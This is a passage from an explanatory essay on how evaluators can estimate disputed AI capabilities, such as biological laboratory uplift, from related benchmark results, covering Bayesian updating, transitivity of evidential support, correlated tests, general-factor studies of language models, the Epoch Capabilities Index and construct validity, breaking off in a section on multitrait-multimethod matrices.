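# Estimating disputed AI capabilities from evidence about related capabilities

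## Disputed capabilities and related evidence

Justen found in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (2025) that OpenAI's o3, a large language model, scored twice as well as expert virologists on the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test. Some researchers and policy experts feared that such a model could guide a person with almost no laboratory experience through producing a virus. Others objected that a written test does not measure the manual skill that laboratory work demands.

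People who evaluate AI systems often face this kind of disagreement, because many of the capabilities that worry them are expensive, slow or dangerous to test. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the laboratory question directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a study in which 153 novices worked on laboratory tasks for eight weeks. The trial ran from June to August 2025, and developers had released newer models by the time the paper appeared in February 2026. Evaluators who need a judgement sooner must use the capabilities they can measure to estimate the ones they can't. Probability theory describes fairly exactly when that reasoning works and how far it should shift an opinion.

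### Capability, performance and elicitation

A capability is what a system can do under suitable conditions, while performance is what it did on one occasion with a particular set of instructions and questions. A model that fails a chemistry question in one phrasing may answer it correctly in another, in which case the failure was not due to a lack of capability.

Most published evidence about performance comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that readers of benchmark scores routinely confuse performance with capability. Anyone who reads a score as capability is making an inference that rests on some theory of what it means to be capable at the task. The simplest such theory dates from the early twentieth century and treats a score as true ability plus random error,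 so that averaging over enough questions gives a good estimate of that ability.

The errors of current models are not random in that way. They shift with the wording of a question, the surrounding conversation, and settings such as the sampling temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words. Jo and Wilson therefore model the score on a question as the sum of the underlying ability, a term for each of these influences, and noise. Asking more questions will average out the noise but won't remove the effect of a badly chosen setting, which shifts every answer.

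Elicitation means finding the conditions under which a model performs best. It can involve better instructions, tools such as a search engine, repeated attempts, or further training on similar tasks. Leaving aside lucky guesses and memorised answers, a score after light elicitation is only a lower bound on capability. But a specialist's results with a model may overstate what an untrained user would get from it, since novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues had trouble getting accurate answers from the models for one of their tasks.

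A capability is disputed if informed people disagree about it and no direct test has settled the disagreement. A related capability is one that evaluators can measure and expect to rise, fall or occur together with the disputed one. Developers sometimes make this distinction themselves. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the virology test as a measure of "risk-relevant virology knowledge" rather than of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

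Disputes about an AI capability are often partly about how to define it. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) distinguishes criteria, which can be measured directly (such as accuracy in arithmetic), from constructs, which are abstractions that can't be (such as "intelligence"). Two people can argue about whether a model "can help a novice" while meaning different things by the phrase. It needs a measurable definition, such as "makes novices 50% more likely to complete this procedure within eight weeks", before evidence can support or undermine the claim.

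A disputed capability usually has several related capabilities, and results on these can support different estimates. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives results for several models on two laboratory tests. All of the models beat the average human score of 40% on virology troubleshooting questions, but none reached the median expert's 42% on open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols. The results don't contradict each other, because the questions and the human comparison groups differ, but they would give quite different impressions of the models if read separately.

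### How far a related capability should move a judgement

Bayesian reasoning treats belief as a matter of degree and uses Bayes's theorem, a result in probability theory, to determine how much evidence should raise or lower it. *Epistemology, Probability, and Science*, a textbook chapter, introduces the theorem. The central quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the claim's prior odds (the odds one gave it before considering the evidence) by the likelihood ratio gives the odds one should give it afterwards.

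As an invented example, let D be the disputed capability and R a related one, and suppose that an evaluator starts with a 50% probability that a system has D. Of the systems that have D, 90% also have R, compared with 60% of those that lack D.

In a hypothetical set of 200 systems, half have D. R is present in 90 of the systems with D and 60 of those without it. Of the 150 systems with R, 90 have D, so learning that a system has R raises the probability of D from 50% to 60%. The likelihood ratio is 90% over 60%, or 1.5. Of the 50 systems without R, only 10 have D, so learning that a system lacks R lowers the probability of D from 50% to 20%. The likelihood ratio in this case is 10% over 40%, or 0.25.

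Finding R raised her estimate by 10 points, and finding it missing would have lowered the estimate by 30. The drop would have been larger because almost every system with D has R, so a system without R is unlikely to have D. Finding R is weaker evidence because most systems without D have it too. If D strictly required R, a system without R could not have D, but finding R would still raise the probability of D only to 62.5%.

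The same asymmetry follows from a constraint on all updating, which is that the possible updated estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the starting estimate. The evaluator starts at 50% and thinks she has a three in four chance of finding R. The result she expects can therefore move her estimate only a little, while the surprising one has to move it a good deal.

The presence of R is strong evidence for D only if systems without D seldom have R. If the 60% in the example were 10%, the same observation would raise the probability of D from 50% to 90%. When nearly every new model does well on a benchmark, success is about as common without D as with it, so the likelihood ratio is close to one and another success barely changes the probability of D.

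The likelihood ratio also doesn't determine the starting probability. On finding R, someone who gave D a 10% probability should move to about 14%, and someone who gave it 90% should move to about 93%. Both have responded correctly to the same evidence, yet they remain almost as far apart as before. Yablo and Fitelson's *When Confirmation Transmits* recalls the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's distinction between two senses of "confirm", which are easy to confuse here. Evidence may make a claim more probable than it was, or it may make the claim probable outright, above some threshold of at least one half. For the sceptic at 14%, R confirms D only in the first sense, and the sceptic still has good reason to think that D is absent.

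So far the evaluator has known for certain whether the system has R, but in practice she has only a test result, which can be wrong. Jo and Wilson describe a family of models from educational testing in which each question has two error rates. The slip probability is the chance that a respondent with the necessary skills answers wrongly, and the guess probability is the chance that a respondent without them answers correctly, by luck or by a shortcut.

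Suppose the test of R as a whole has a slip rate of 10% and a guess rate of 30%, meaning that 90% of systems with R pass and 30% of systems without R also pass. Suppose also that the result depends on D only through R. Among 100 systems with D, 81 of the 90 that have R pass, as do 3 of the 10 that lack it, for a total of 84. Among 100 systems without D, 54 of the 60 that have R pass, as do 12 of the 40 that lack it, for a total of 66. A pass therefore moves the probability of D to 84 out of 150, or 56%, and a failure moves it to 16 out of 50, or 32%. Each result moves the estimate less than it would move if we knew for certain whether the system had R.

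Poor elicitation raises the slip rate, which weakens the evidence from a failure more than the evidence from a pass. If clumsy prompts let only half of the systems with R pass, and the guess rate stays at 30%, a failure lowers the probability of D from 50% to just 47%. An evaluator who wants to treat a failed test as reassuring needs to show that she tested the model under good conditions.

| What the evaluator learns (invented figures, prior 50%) | How often, with D | How often, without D | Likelihood ratio | Probability of D afterwards |
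|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system has R | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| The system lacks R | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 20% |
| The system passes the test of R | 84% | 66% | 1.27 | 56% |
| The system fails the test of R | 16% | 34% | 0.47 | 32% |
| The system fails after poor elicitation | 52% | 58% | 0.90 | 47% |

### When support does not pass along a chain

Passing a test can support the claim that an AI has a related capability R, and having R can support the claim that it has a disputed capability D, without the pass supporting D. This can happen even when having R logically entails having D.

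Yablo and Fitelson show this with a card drawn at random from a standard deck. Learning that the card is black doubles the chance that it is the ace of spades, from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26. If it is the ace of spades, it must be an ace. Yet the chance that it is an ace stays at 1 in 13, because 4 of the 52 cards are aces and so are 2 of the 26 black ones. Learning that the card is black rules out the two red aces, which exactly offsets the increased chance of the two black ones.

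The outcome can be much worse than a cancellation. Yablo and Fitelson give an example in which a piece of evidence raises the probability of a claim from 1% to 50% but lowers the probability of one of its logical consequences from 99% to 50%. Inferences can also fail when chained together, even if each step is highly probable. For example, every penguin is a bird and most kinds of bird can fly, but penguins cannot. Roche examines this problem in *A condition for transitivity in high probability*.

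In *Confirmation, Transitivity, and Moore*, Roche and Shogenji give an example closer to the problem of AI evaluation. Learning that someone is an academic philosopher makes it more likely that she has a doctorate, and having a doctorate makes good pay more likely. It does not follow that being an academic philosopher makes good pay more likely. Doctorates may predict good pay in general, but philosophers need not be typical of people who have doctorates. Similarly, a language model may not be typical of those with virology knowledge. People who can answer hard questions about failed experiments have mostly spent years in laboratories, so their knowledge is a good sign of practical skill, but a model could have learned the same answers from text alone.

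Tomoji Shogenji identified a condition that restores the chain, in *A Condition for Transitivity in Probabilistic Support* (2003). Support passes from the evidence to the final claim if the middle fact screens off the evidence from that claim. In plain terms, once one knows whether the middle fact holds, the evidence makes no further difference to the probability of the claim. With x for the evidence, y for the middle fact and z for the claim, the condition is:

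P(z | x and y) = P(z | y), and P(z | x and not-y) = P(z | not-y).

The card example violates the not-y part of the condition. Even if we know that the card is not the ace of spades, its colour still affects the probability that it is an ace, because three of the 51 remaining cards are aces but only one of the 25 remaining black cards is. In the invented example, the condition holds by assumption, because the test result depends on D only through R.

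Screening off also fixes the size of the effect. Roche, in *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support*, outlines Shogenji's proof, which arrives at this expression for the rise in the probability of z:

[P(z | y) − P(z)] × [P(y | x) − P(y)] ÷ [1 − P(y)]

If x supports y and y supports z, every bracket in the formula is positive, so x must support z. In the invented figures, R is present in 75% of all the systems and in 90% of those that pass the test, so a pass takes the evaluator 60% of the way from her starting estimate of R to certainty. Certainty about R would raise her estimate of D by 10 points, so a pass raises it by 60% of that, or 6 points, from 50% to 56%. *Probabilistic Semantics and Defaults* (2013) describes the same weakening of support at each inference of this kind. A long argument from a benchmark to a skill, then to a whole job and then to a harm can therefore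 give its conclusion very little support, even when every step is sound.

Exact screening off is a demanding requirement, but Roche proved in 2012 that a weaker one is enough, in which both equals signs become "greater than or equal to". Once we know whether the middle fact holds, the evidence may still raise the probability of the claim, but it must not lower it. Suppose that Sally, who is reliable, reports that a neighbour's new car is a Ferrari. Her report supports the claim that it is a sports car, and would still give that claim some support if she had the make wrong, because she probably saw something that looked like a Ferrari. Likewise, if the questions in a test of R also draw on part of D, the extra dependence strengthens the inference.

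Among systems that have R, those that pass the test might be less likely to have D. A pass still makes D more likely overall if this effect is smaller than the increase that comes from R being more likely. If the effect is larger, a pass makes D less likely. That could happen if developers trained some models on questions closely resembling the test. Passes would then come disproportionately from systems whose grasp of R extends little beyond the test's format, and these systems might have D less often than other systems with R. An estimate of D can therefore depend as much on how a model came to pass as on the pass itself.

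### Why two similar tests are not two pieces of evidence

Evaluators rarely rely on a single test, and several passes look more convincing than one. How much more convincing they should be depends on what the tests have in common. An evaluator may multiply the likelihood ratios of two results only if passing one test does not change the probability of passing the other, both among systems with the disputed capability, D, and among systems without it.

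Two tests of R in the invented example do not meet this requirement, since a system that passes one probably has R and will therefore probably pass the other. Multiplying their likelihood ratios anyway gives 1.62, and a probability for D of 62%. This is too high, because an evaluator who knew that the system had R would put D at only 60%, and passing tests of R cannot be stronger evidence for D than knowing that the system has R. The correct probability is 59% if the two tests make their errors independently, and 56%, the same as for one test, if they always agree.

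The error grows with the number of tests. Treating ten passes as independent evidence would raise the estimate for D to 92%, when the correct figure is still just under 60%.

This error is easy to make with real evaluations. *Beam Model Technical Report* covers the Virology Capabilities Test, using only the 107 questions that need no images, and a Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. Both deal with laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. The pathogen test concentrates on organisms that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons, so a high score on it is new evidence about knowledge of those organisms. It is much weaker as new evidence that a model could help someone in a laboratory, because both tests measure knowledge and any gap between knowledge and practical help affects them both.

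Two benchmarks on quite different subjects may also share a source of error if an evaluator runs both with the same prompt and settings. Theories of human testing usually assume that, for a person of given ability, a mistake on one question is independent of a mistake on the next. Jo and Wilson argue that current AI systems systematically violate this assumption, because features such as formatting or context can shift many answers together. A new result adds most when its possible sources of error differ from those of earlier tests, as when an evaluator follows a written exam by watching people use the model at work.

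### Three views about the link

The 90% and 60% figures have to come from outside this arithmetic. Evaluators can estimate such figures from earlier models that were tested for both capabilities, if the pattern holds for the new model, or they can argue for them from an account of how the capabilities work. People who disagree about a capability often accept the same rules for updating but differ over these figures, and three views on them recur.

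One view is that a single general ability accounts for most of the variation in scores across tests, so strong results on many benchmarks make almost any other capability more likely. Another is that a score on a related test is weak evidence until researchers have stated and tested a theory linking what the test measures to the disputed capability. The third is that related tests can rule a capability out, because a system that fails at a necessary step cannot complete the whole task, but passing them does not establish that the capability is present.

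## The view that one general ability explains most scores

A language model that does well in mathematics usually does well in coding, science and general knowledge too. If this pattern extends to untested tasks, an evaluator can estimate a disputed capability from the model's general level of performance, without needing a theory of how the capability works or a test of a similar capability.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, used rank correlation to measure how closely benchmarks agree on the ranking of models. A correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The median over all pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. When Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", the median was 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A benchmark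 from another field therefore predicts how models will rank almost as well as one from the same field.

Epoch AI's account of the study gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in the summary but 15 in the analysis, which also swaps the 0.79 and the 0.68. The summary's order is more plausible, because tests in the same field have more in common. Some of the correlations may rest on as few as five models. Including models from many years also raises the correlations, since a 2025 model will outscore one from 2019 on almost any benchmark.

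### Early studies of a general factor

The idea dates from 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a single "general intelligence" lay behind all the scores. Psychologists use factor analysis to look for a small number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that would explain why scores rise and fall together. In tests of people, one general factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation, according to Krakauer (2026) in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

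In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues applied the method to the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They concluded that the models' capabilities were "not monolithic", because three factors explained the scores better than one. They interpreted the factors as comprehension, reasoning and core language modelling (the ability to predict the next word of a text). Together the three accounted for 82% of the variation in scores.

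Those results weaken the case for a general ability less than they seem to, because the factors were correlated, with a correlation of 0.51 between reasoning and comprehension. But models with extra training in following instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor and lower on the language modelling factor, which would be odd if training could only raise or lower one underlying ability. The sample was small and the three-factor model fitted the data rather poorly.

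A much larger sample gave a stronger general factor. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started from 3,862 models on a public website and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The correlations between their 12 tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. They had expected four narrower factors as well but found only one, which covered knowledge and reading. They warned that the tests covered a narrower range than a full intelligence test for people. None tested spatial ability, for example, and similar tests make a general factor look stronger.

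Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used this pattern to make predictions in their 2024 conference paper, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. Across 77 models and eight standard benchmarks, a single dimension accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and three dimensions for about 97%. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they then fitted the relation between these dimensions and performance on agent tasks, in which a model has to take a series of actions. The fitted relation predicted how well the much stronger GPT-4 would do on these tasks. This is close to what an evaluator of a disputed capability wants to do, although the prediction drew on several dimensions and programming skill mattered most.

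Later studies have also found a large first factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer found that one factor accounted for 90% among 19 models on five benchmarks. These percentages are hard to compare because each depends on which models and tests the researchers chose. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) reports that two dimensions, general capability and a lean towards certain subjects, were enough to predict missing scores.

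Krakauer also found signs that the general factor may be weakening. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models released after September 2024, when developers began releasing models trained to reason at length before answering. If that decline is real, a model's general ability is now a poorer guide to its performance on any particular task. But the later group contained just four models, and Krakauer describes the result as provisional.

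### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI uses the pattern to give each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the calculation, which comes from educational testing, where it allows examiners to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has an ability. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise with ability. The formula is:

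expected score = logistic(slope × (ability − difficulty))

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), converts any number into a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%.

A model with an ability of 2 is one unit above a benchmark's difficulty of 1. If the benchmark has a slope of 1.5, multiplying that one-unit gap by the slope gives 1.5, which the logistic function turns into an expected score of about 82%. Another unit of ability would raise the score only to 95%, because the curve flattens as it approaches 100%. With a slope of 0.5, the original model would score 62%.

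Real benchmarks differ a good deal in slope. Epoch AI estimates the same difficulty, 145.4, for WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles). A model needs to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A model with an ECI of 150 should therefore score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

Nobody can observe abilities or difficulties directly, so Epoch AI estimates them all together from the scores. This is possible because some models have taken more than one benchmark. Suppose that model A scores 73% on an easy test and 27% on a hard one, and that both tests have a slope of 1. Its ability must be one unit above the difficulty of the easy test and one unit below that of the hard test, so the difficulties are two units apart. Model B takes only the hard test and scores 50%. B's ability therefore equals the difficulty of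 the hard test, which is two units above that of the easy test, so its expected score on the easy test, which it never took, is 88%.

In practice the scores are noisy and the slopes are unknown too, so the method needs many models that have taken some of the same benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) developed the first version of the method, using 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is about a fifth of the scores there would be if every model had taken every benchmark. The paper estimated the abilities, difficulties and slopes by bringing the predicted scores as close as possible to the actual ones. The current index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, and gives a range of plausible values for nearly every model. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, because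 a score near either end of the curve gives little information about its ability.

Ho and colleagues' predictions accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. However, they had fitted the index to those same scores, so the figures show that one number per model can summarise the data rather well, but not that it can predict scores on a new test. They did a harder check with time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. They fitted the link between the index and time horizons on about 60% of the models, and their predictions for the rest accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons.

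Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) tested prediction more directly in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*. They used a system's answers to 16 chosen questions to predict its scores on 112 held-out tasks, with an average error of less than 7%. Their statistical model gave each system several abilities instead of one, so the result supports the view that a few abilities explain most scores more than the view that a single ability does.

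All of these predictions require an estimate of the new task's difficulty as well as the model's ability. In the example above, model B's score on the easy test was predictable only because model A had taken it. If no model has taken a test of the disputed capability, the evaluator has to guess its difficulty, and that guess can affect the prediction more than anything she knows about the model. For a model with an ability of 2 and a task with a slope of 1.5, the expected score is 82% if the difficulty is 1 and 18% if the difficulty is 3.

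A few early results may not be enough to estimate a benchmark's difficulty accurately. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest and hardest benchmarks because few models had yet done well on them. An evaluator who relied on such an overestimate would expect the next models to keep failing for longer than they will.

### Principal components and the Claude models

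The index's prediction errors are not entirely random. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. Developers seem to have made their models good at different things.

Principal component analysis is a way to look for such patterns without deciding beforehand what they are. The first component is a weighted sum of the benchmark scores, with weights chosen so that models differ on this sum as much as possible. The second component is another weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.

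If two benchmarks are measured on the same scale and have a correlation of 0.73, the first component is effectively the average of the two scores. It accounts for about 87% of the variation. The second component is the difference between the scores and accounts for the other 13%. Each component would account for half if the benchmarks were uncorrelated, so a large first component means that many scores move together.

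In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham ran this analysis on the data behind the ECI. He used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and filled in missing scores from those of similar models. The first component accounted for about half of the variation. It gave every benchmark a positive and fairly similar weight, so it amounts to a measure of general capability.

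Burnham compared the other components with those he obtained from random data. Only the second came close to standing out. Models scored high on it if they were good at acting as agents, such as by operating a computer, but poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest scores were all versions of Claude and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so Burnham called the component "Claudiness".

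The difference has persisted, though it may be shrinking. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that recent Claude models still do better on software engineering than their general level would suggest. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 fell short in mathematics by no more than one ECI point, less than earlier versions did.

Some of the variation beyond these two components may reflect real skills rather than noise. If only one benchmark measured a skill, the analysis couldn't distinguish that skill from random error, because both would affect only that benchmark's scores. A disputed capability might depend on such a skill. Finding no third component shows that the existing benchmarks don't share another strong pattern, but a capability that none of them measures could still vary independently.

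### One deep ability or many separate ones

Burnham gives two explanations for the large first component. In what he calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to improve each one separately. Customers want models that are good at many things, so developers improve them all at the same time.

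Benchmark scores would look much the same whether they came from one general ability or several separate ones. Suppose that coding and mathematics draw on completely separate abilities, and that each new model comes from a richer developer that spends more on both. Later models will do better on both kinds of test, and the scores will be highly correlated even though an improvement in coding does nothing for mathematics. A researcher who has only the scores will find a large general factor but can't tell whether it comes from a shared ability or from higher spending.

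The explanations lead to different predictions about capabilities that developers have not tried to improve. If the deep explanation is right, a model that is much better than its predecessors at mathematics and coding will probably also be better at coaching a novice through laboratory work, even if nobody trained it for that. Under the contingent explanation, the model's general level is good evidence only about the kinds of task its developer worked on. Developers have little commercial reason to train many of the capabilities that worry evaluators, so this disagreement matters more to evaluators than to someone choosing a model for office work.

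There is some evidence for each explanation. AlphaGo, a system that played the board game Go better than any person, could do nothing else, which fits the contingent explanation. Early language models, by contrast, learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, but they overtook specialised systems at many language tasks. Burnham took Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and that focus had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. He saw stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries, which they would have less reason to buy if general improvement were enough. But he noted that such training might also improve models at other tasks.

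Psychologists have argued for a century over whether one general ability explains most of people's test scores. Krakauer distinguishes the general factor, which is a statistical summary of the scores, from general intelligence, which would be a cause of them. Critics of Spearman accepted the summary but argued that it could arise because different tests draw on overlapping sets of mental processes. Language models' scores may also be correlated partly because the models all learned from much the same text on the internet.

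Burnham suggests testing models on something unusual that they could not have seen in training, to see whether the results follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also tend to attract the most attention, which would make the evidence for a general ability look weaker than it is.

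### Objections to the scale and the choice of benchmarks

Someone who accepts a general factor may still doubt that the ECI measures it in meaningful units. The ECI would fit the benchmark scores equally well if Epoch AI added 100 to every ability and difficulty, or doubled them all and halved the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI says in its *FAQ* that a value means nothing in isolation, but that the scale is linear, so a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it.

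The objection is that this equal spacing comes from the formula and not from the models. Suppose three models score 50%, 73% and 95% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. The logistic curve puts them 0, 1 and 3 units above the benchmark's difficulty, so the second gap is twice as large as the first. If ability rose in a straight line with the score, the two gaps would be almost equal. Data from many benchmarks narrow the choice of curve only if every benchmark follows the same basic shape, and there is no particular reason to expect that. The order of the models is much more certain than the distances between them.

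As models master existing benchmarks, people write new ones with questions meant to separate the leading systems. Many benchmarks introduced since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the strengths of the reasoning models that appeared in the same period. Ho and colleagues estimated that progress on their scale became nearly twice as fast from April 2024, but some of that acceleration could reflect a shift in what the benchmarks measured. Developers can also train for well-known benchmarks, which Epoch AI says may lead it to overestimate some models.

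Defenders can reply that predicting an untested score does not require a natural unit. If someone stretched part of the ability scale and adjusted the curves to match, every predicted score would stay the same. To tell whether a new model is above the level at which earlier models began to succeed at a task, an evaluator needs to know only the models' order on the scale. The objection about units is much more serious for claims about how fast AI is improving than for claims about whether a particular model can do a particular thing.

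The reply is weaker when applied to the choice of benchmarks, because a different selection could change the order of the models as well as the distances between them. Adding several coding benchmarks would favour Claude. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. But the high correlations limit how much the selection can matter. If most benchmarks rank models in a similar way, most selections of them will too, and a sceptic can test this by recalculating the index with a different set, or with only those benchmarks that existed before the model did.

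That defence covers only the kinds of task that already have benchmarks. Almost all of the 59 benchmarks in the current index involve answering questions, solving puzzles, writing code or working with software. None of them measures whether a person who follows a model's advice can complete a laboratory procedure. No recalculation of the index from these benchmarks can show that such a task would follow the same pattern.

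### What a related capability adds to the general level

If one general ability explained everything that scores have in common, a test of a related capability would have no special value. In the formal single-factor model in *AI Cartography* (2026), each score depends on general ability, to an extent that varies by test, and on an additive error that is unrelated to the errors on other tests. Therefore, if an evaluator already knows an AI system's general ability, its score on a related capability provides no further evidence about the disputed one, and the score's likelihood ratio is exactly one.

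A related test would still be useful to an evaluator who knew nothing else about the model, because a pass would be evidence of high general ability. But a chess benchmark could be just as useful as a virology benchmark if it tracked general ability equally closely.

Epoch AI's correlations suggest that the truth is near this extreme but not quite at it, since benchmarks in the same category agree somewhat more than benchmarks in different ones. A rough estimate of the difference treats the medians as ordinary correlations and assumes that tests from different categories share only general ability. The correlation between two such tests is then the product of their correlations with general ability, so the cross-category median of 0.68 implies that each test has a correlation of about 0.82 with general ability. Squaring 0.82 gives the share of the variation in each score that general ability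 explains, about 68%.

| What the evaluator knows about the model | Variation in an untested score that this explains |
|---|---|
| One score from a different category | 46% |
| One score from the same category | 62% |
| Its exact general level | 68% |
| Its exact general level and one score from the same category | 72% |

On these assumptions, an evaluator who can run only one test should choose a closely related one. But if she already knows the model's general level from many other benchmarks, the related test raises the share only from 68% to 72%. Errors in the original correlations could easily exceed that gain. The benchmark categories are also broad, so a test much more closely related to the disputed capability might add more.

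A related test adds evidence only to the extent that its result differs from what the model's general level would predict. Epoch AI calculates separate indices for certain subjects, and its *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. An evaluator who already knew the overall score should count only the extra five points as new evidence about a disputed mathematical capability. Similarly, o3's high score on the Virology Capabilities Test partly reflects its general strength, which other benchmarks had already shown. To learn more from the score, an evaluator would have to show that o3 knew more virology than other models of its general level, and that this additional knowledge helps a person do laboratory work.

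## The view that a tested theory must link the two capabilities

An evaluator cannot tell from a correlation between two scores whether one capability depends on the other or developers have simply been improving both. Suppose models that score high on written virology questions have also tended to be good at coaching novices in the laboratory. Training a model on thousands of extra virology questions without making it larger should improve its coaching if coaching draws on virology knowledge, but not if the two had merely improved together as models grew.

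People who hold this view want a theory of how the two capabilities are related that is specific enough to be proved wrong, and they want it tested. Until then, they treat a score on a test of the related capability as weak evidence of the disputed one.

### Nomological networks

Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone tested language models. No instrument measures anxiety directly, so a researcher who writes an anxiety questionnaire has no direct measurement to check it against. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed checking the questionnaire against a theory made up of connected laws, which they called a nomological network. Some of the laws connect an abstract quantity such as anxiety to things that researchers can observe, while others connect abstract quantities to each other. The laws may be statistical. Anxiety gets its meaning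 from the laws in which it appears, and at least some laws in the network must involve observations.

Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a questionnaire, X, whose scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. But someone who claims that X measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl then imagine that X also correlates with how tense the students' fraternity brothers rate them (0.45) and with how badly the students think while receiving painful electric shocks (0.55), but has almost no correlation with their career aims or social class. These results would be expected if X measured anxiety but not if it measured ambition, so they make the case for anxiety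 much stronger, even though none of the correlations is very high.

An evaluator could do the same for laboratory coaching. Her theory might be that a model with more virology knowledge spots more of a novice's mistakes, that catching those mistakes early helps the novice finish the procedure, and that skill at chess makes no difference to either. She can test the first link cheaply by showing models descriptions of botched experiments, before she pays for a trial of the second. If chess scores predicted coaching as well as virology scores did, she would have to doubt that virology knowledge was responsible for good coaching.

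A well-tested theory can also extend a measurement to cases where the usual test can't be used. Cronbach and Meehl point out that physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a room as the same quantity, although they measure the two in completely different ways. They can do so because the theory of heat connects the measurements. An evaluator would like to do something similar when a direct test is too dangerous to run, but nobody has a theory of language models nearly as good as the theory of heat.

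The network idea also helps explain why some disputes continue after both sides have seen the same data. Suppose one researcher uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes suppressed hostility. The same evidence may persuade the second researcher that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it doesn't. Cronbach and Meehl concluded that researchers have to accept roughly the same network before they can use a test to settle a dispute.

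### Convergent and discriminant validity

In *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, a page of an online textbook on research methods, Trochim remarks that the nomological network was useful as theory but came without a procedure. Campbell and Fiske (1959) supplied one in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They started by observing that a score reflects the method of measurement as well as the thing being measured. Scores on two questionnaires about different subjects may correlate partly because some people tend to tick "yes" whatever the question.

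Campbell and Fiske propose measuring at least two qualities, each by at least two methods, and comparing all the correlations. Measures of the same quality should agree even when the methods differ, which is convergent validity. Measures of different qualities should agree less, which is discriminant validity. Campbell and Fiske use a 1937 study of drives in laboratory animals to show how badly real measures can do. Hunger and thirst, both measured with an activity wheel, correlated at 0.87, about as high as the correlation between repeated measurements of either drive. Hunger measured with the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured by a different apparatus, which indicates that the wheel influenced the scores more than the drives did.

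The example below uses invented figures to apply the procedure to language models. The two abilities are knowing laboratory methods and finding the fault in a failed experiment. The two ways of testing them are a multiple-choice exam and a live session in which the model advises a person and an observer grades the advice.

| Pair of scores | What they have in common | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
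| Knowledge exam, knowledge session | Ability | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Fault-finding exam, fault-finding session | Ability | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Knowledge exam, fault-finding exam | Format | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Knowledge session, fault-finding session | Format | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Knowledge exam, fault-finding session | Neither | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Fault-finding exam, knowledge session | Neither | 0.60 | 0.05 |

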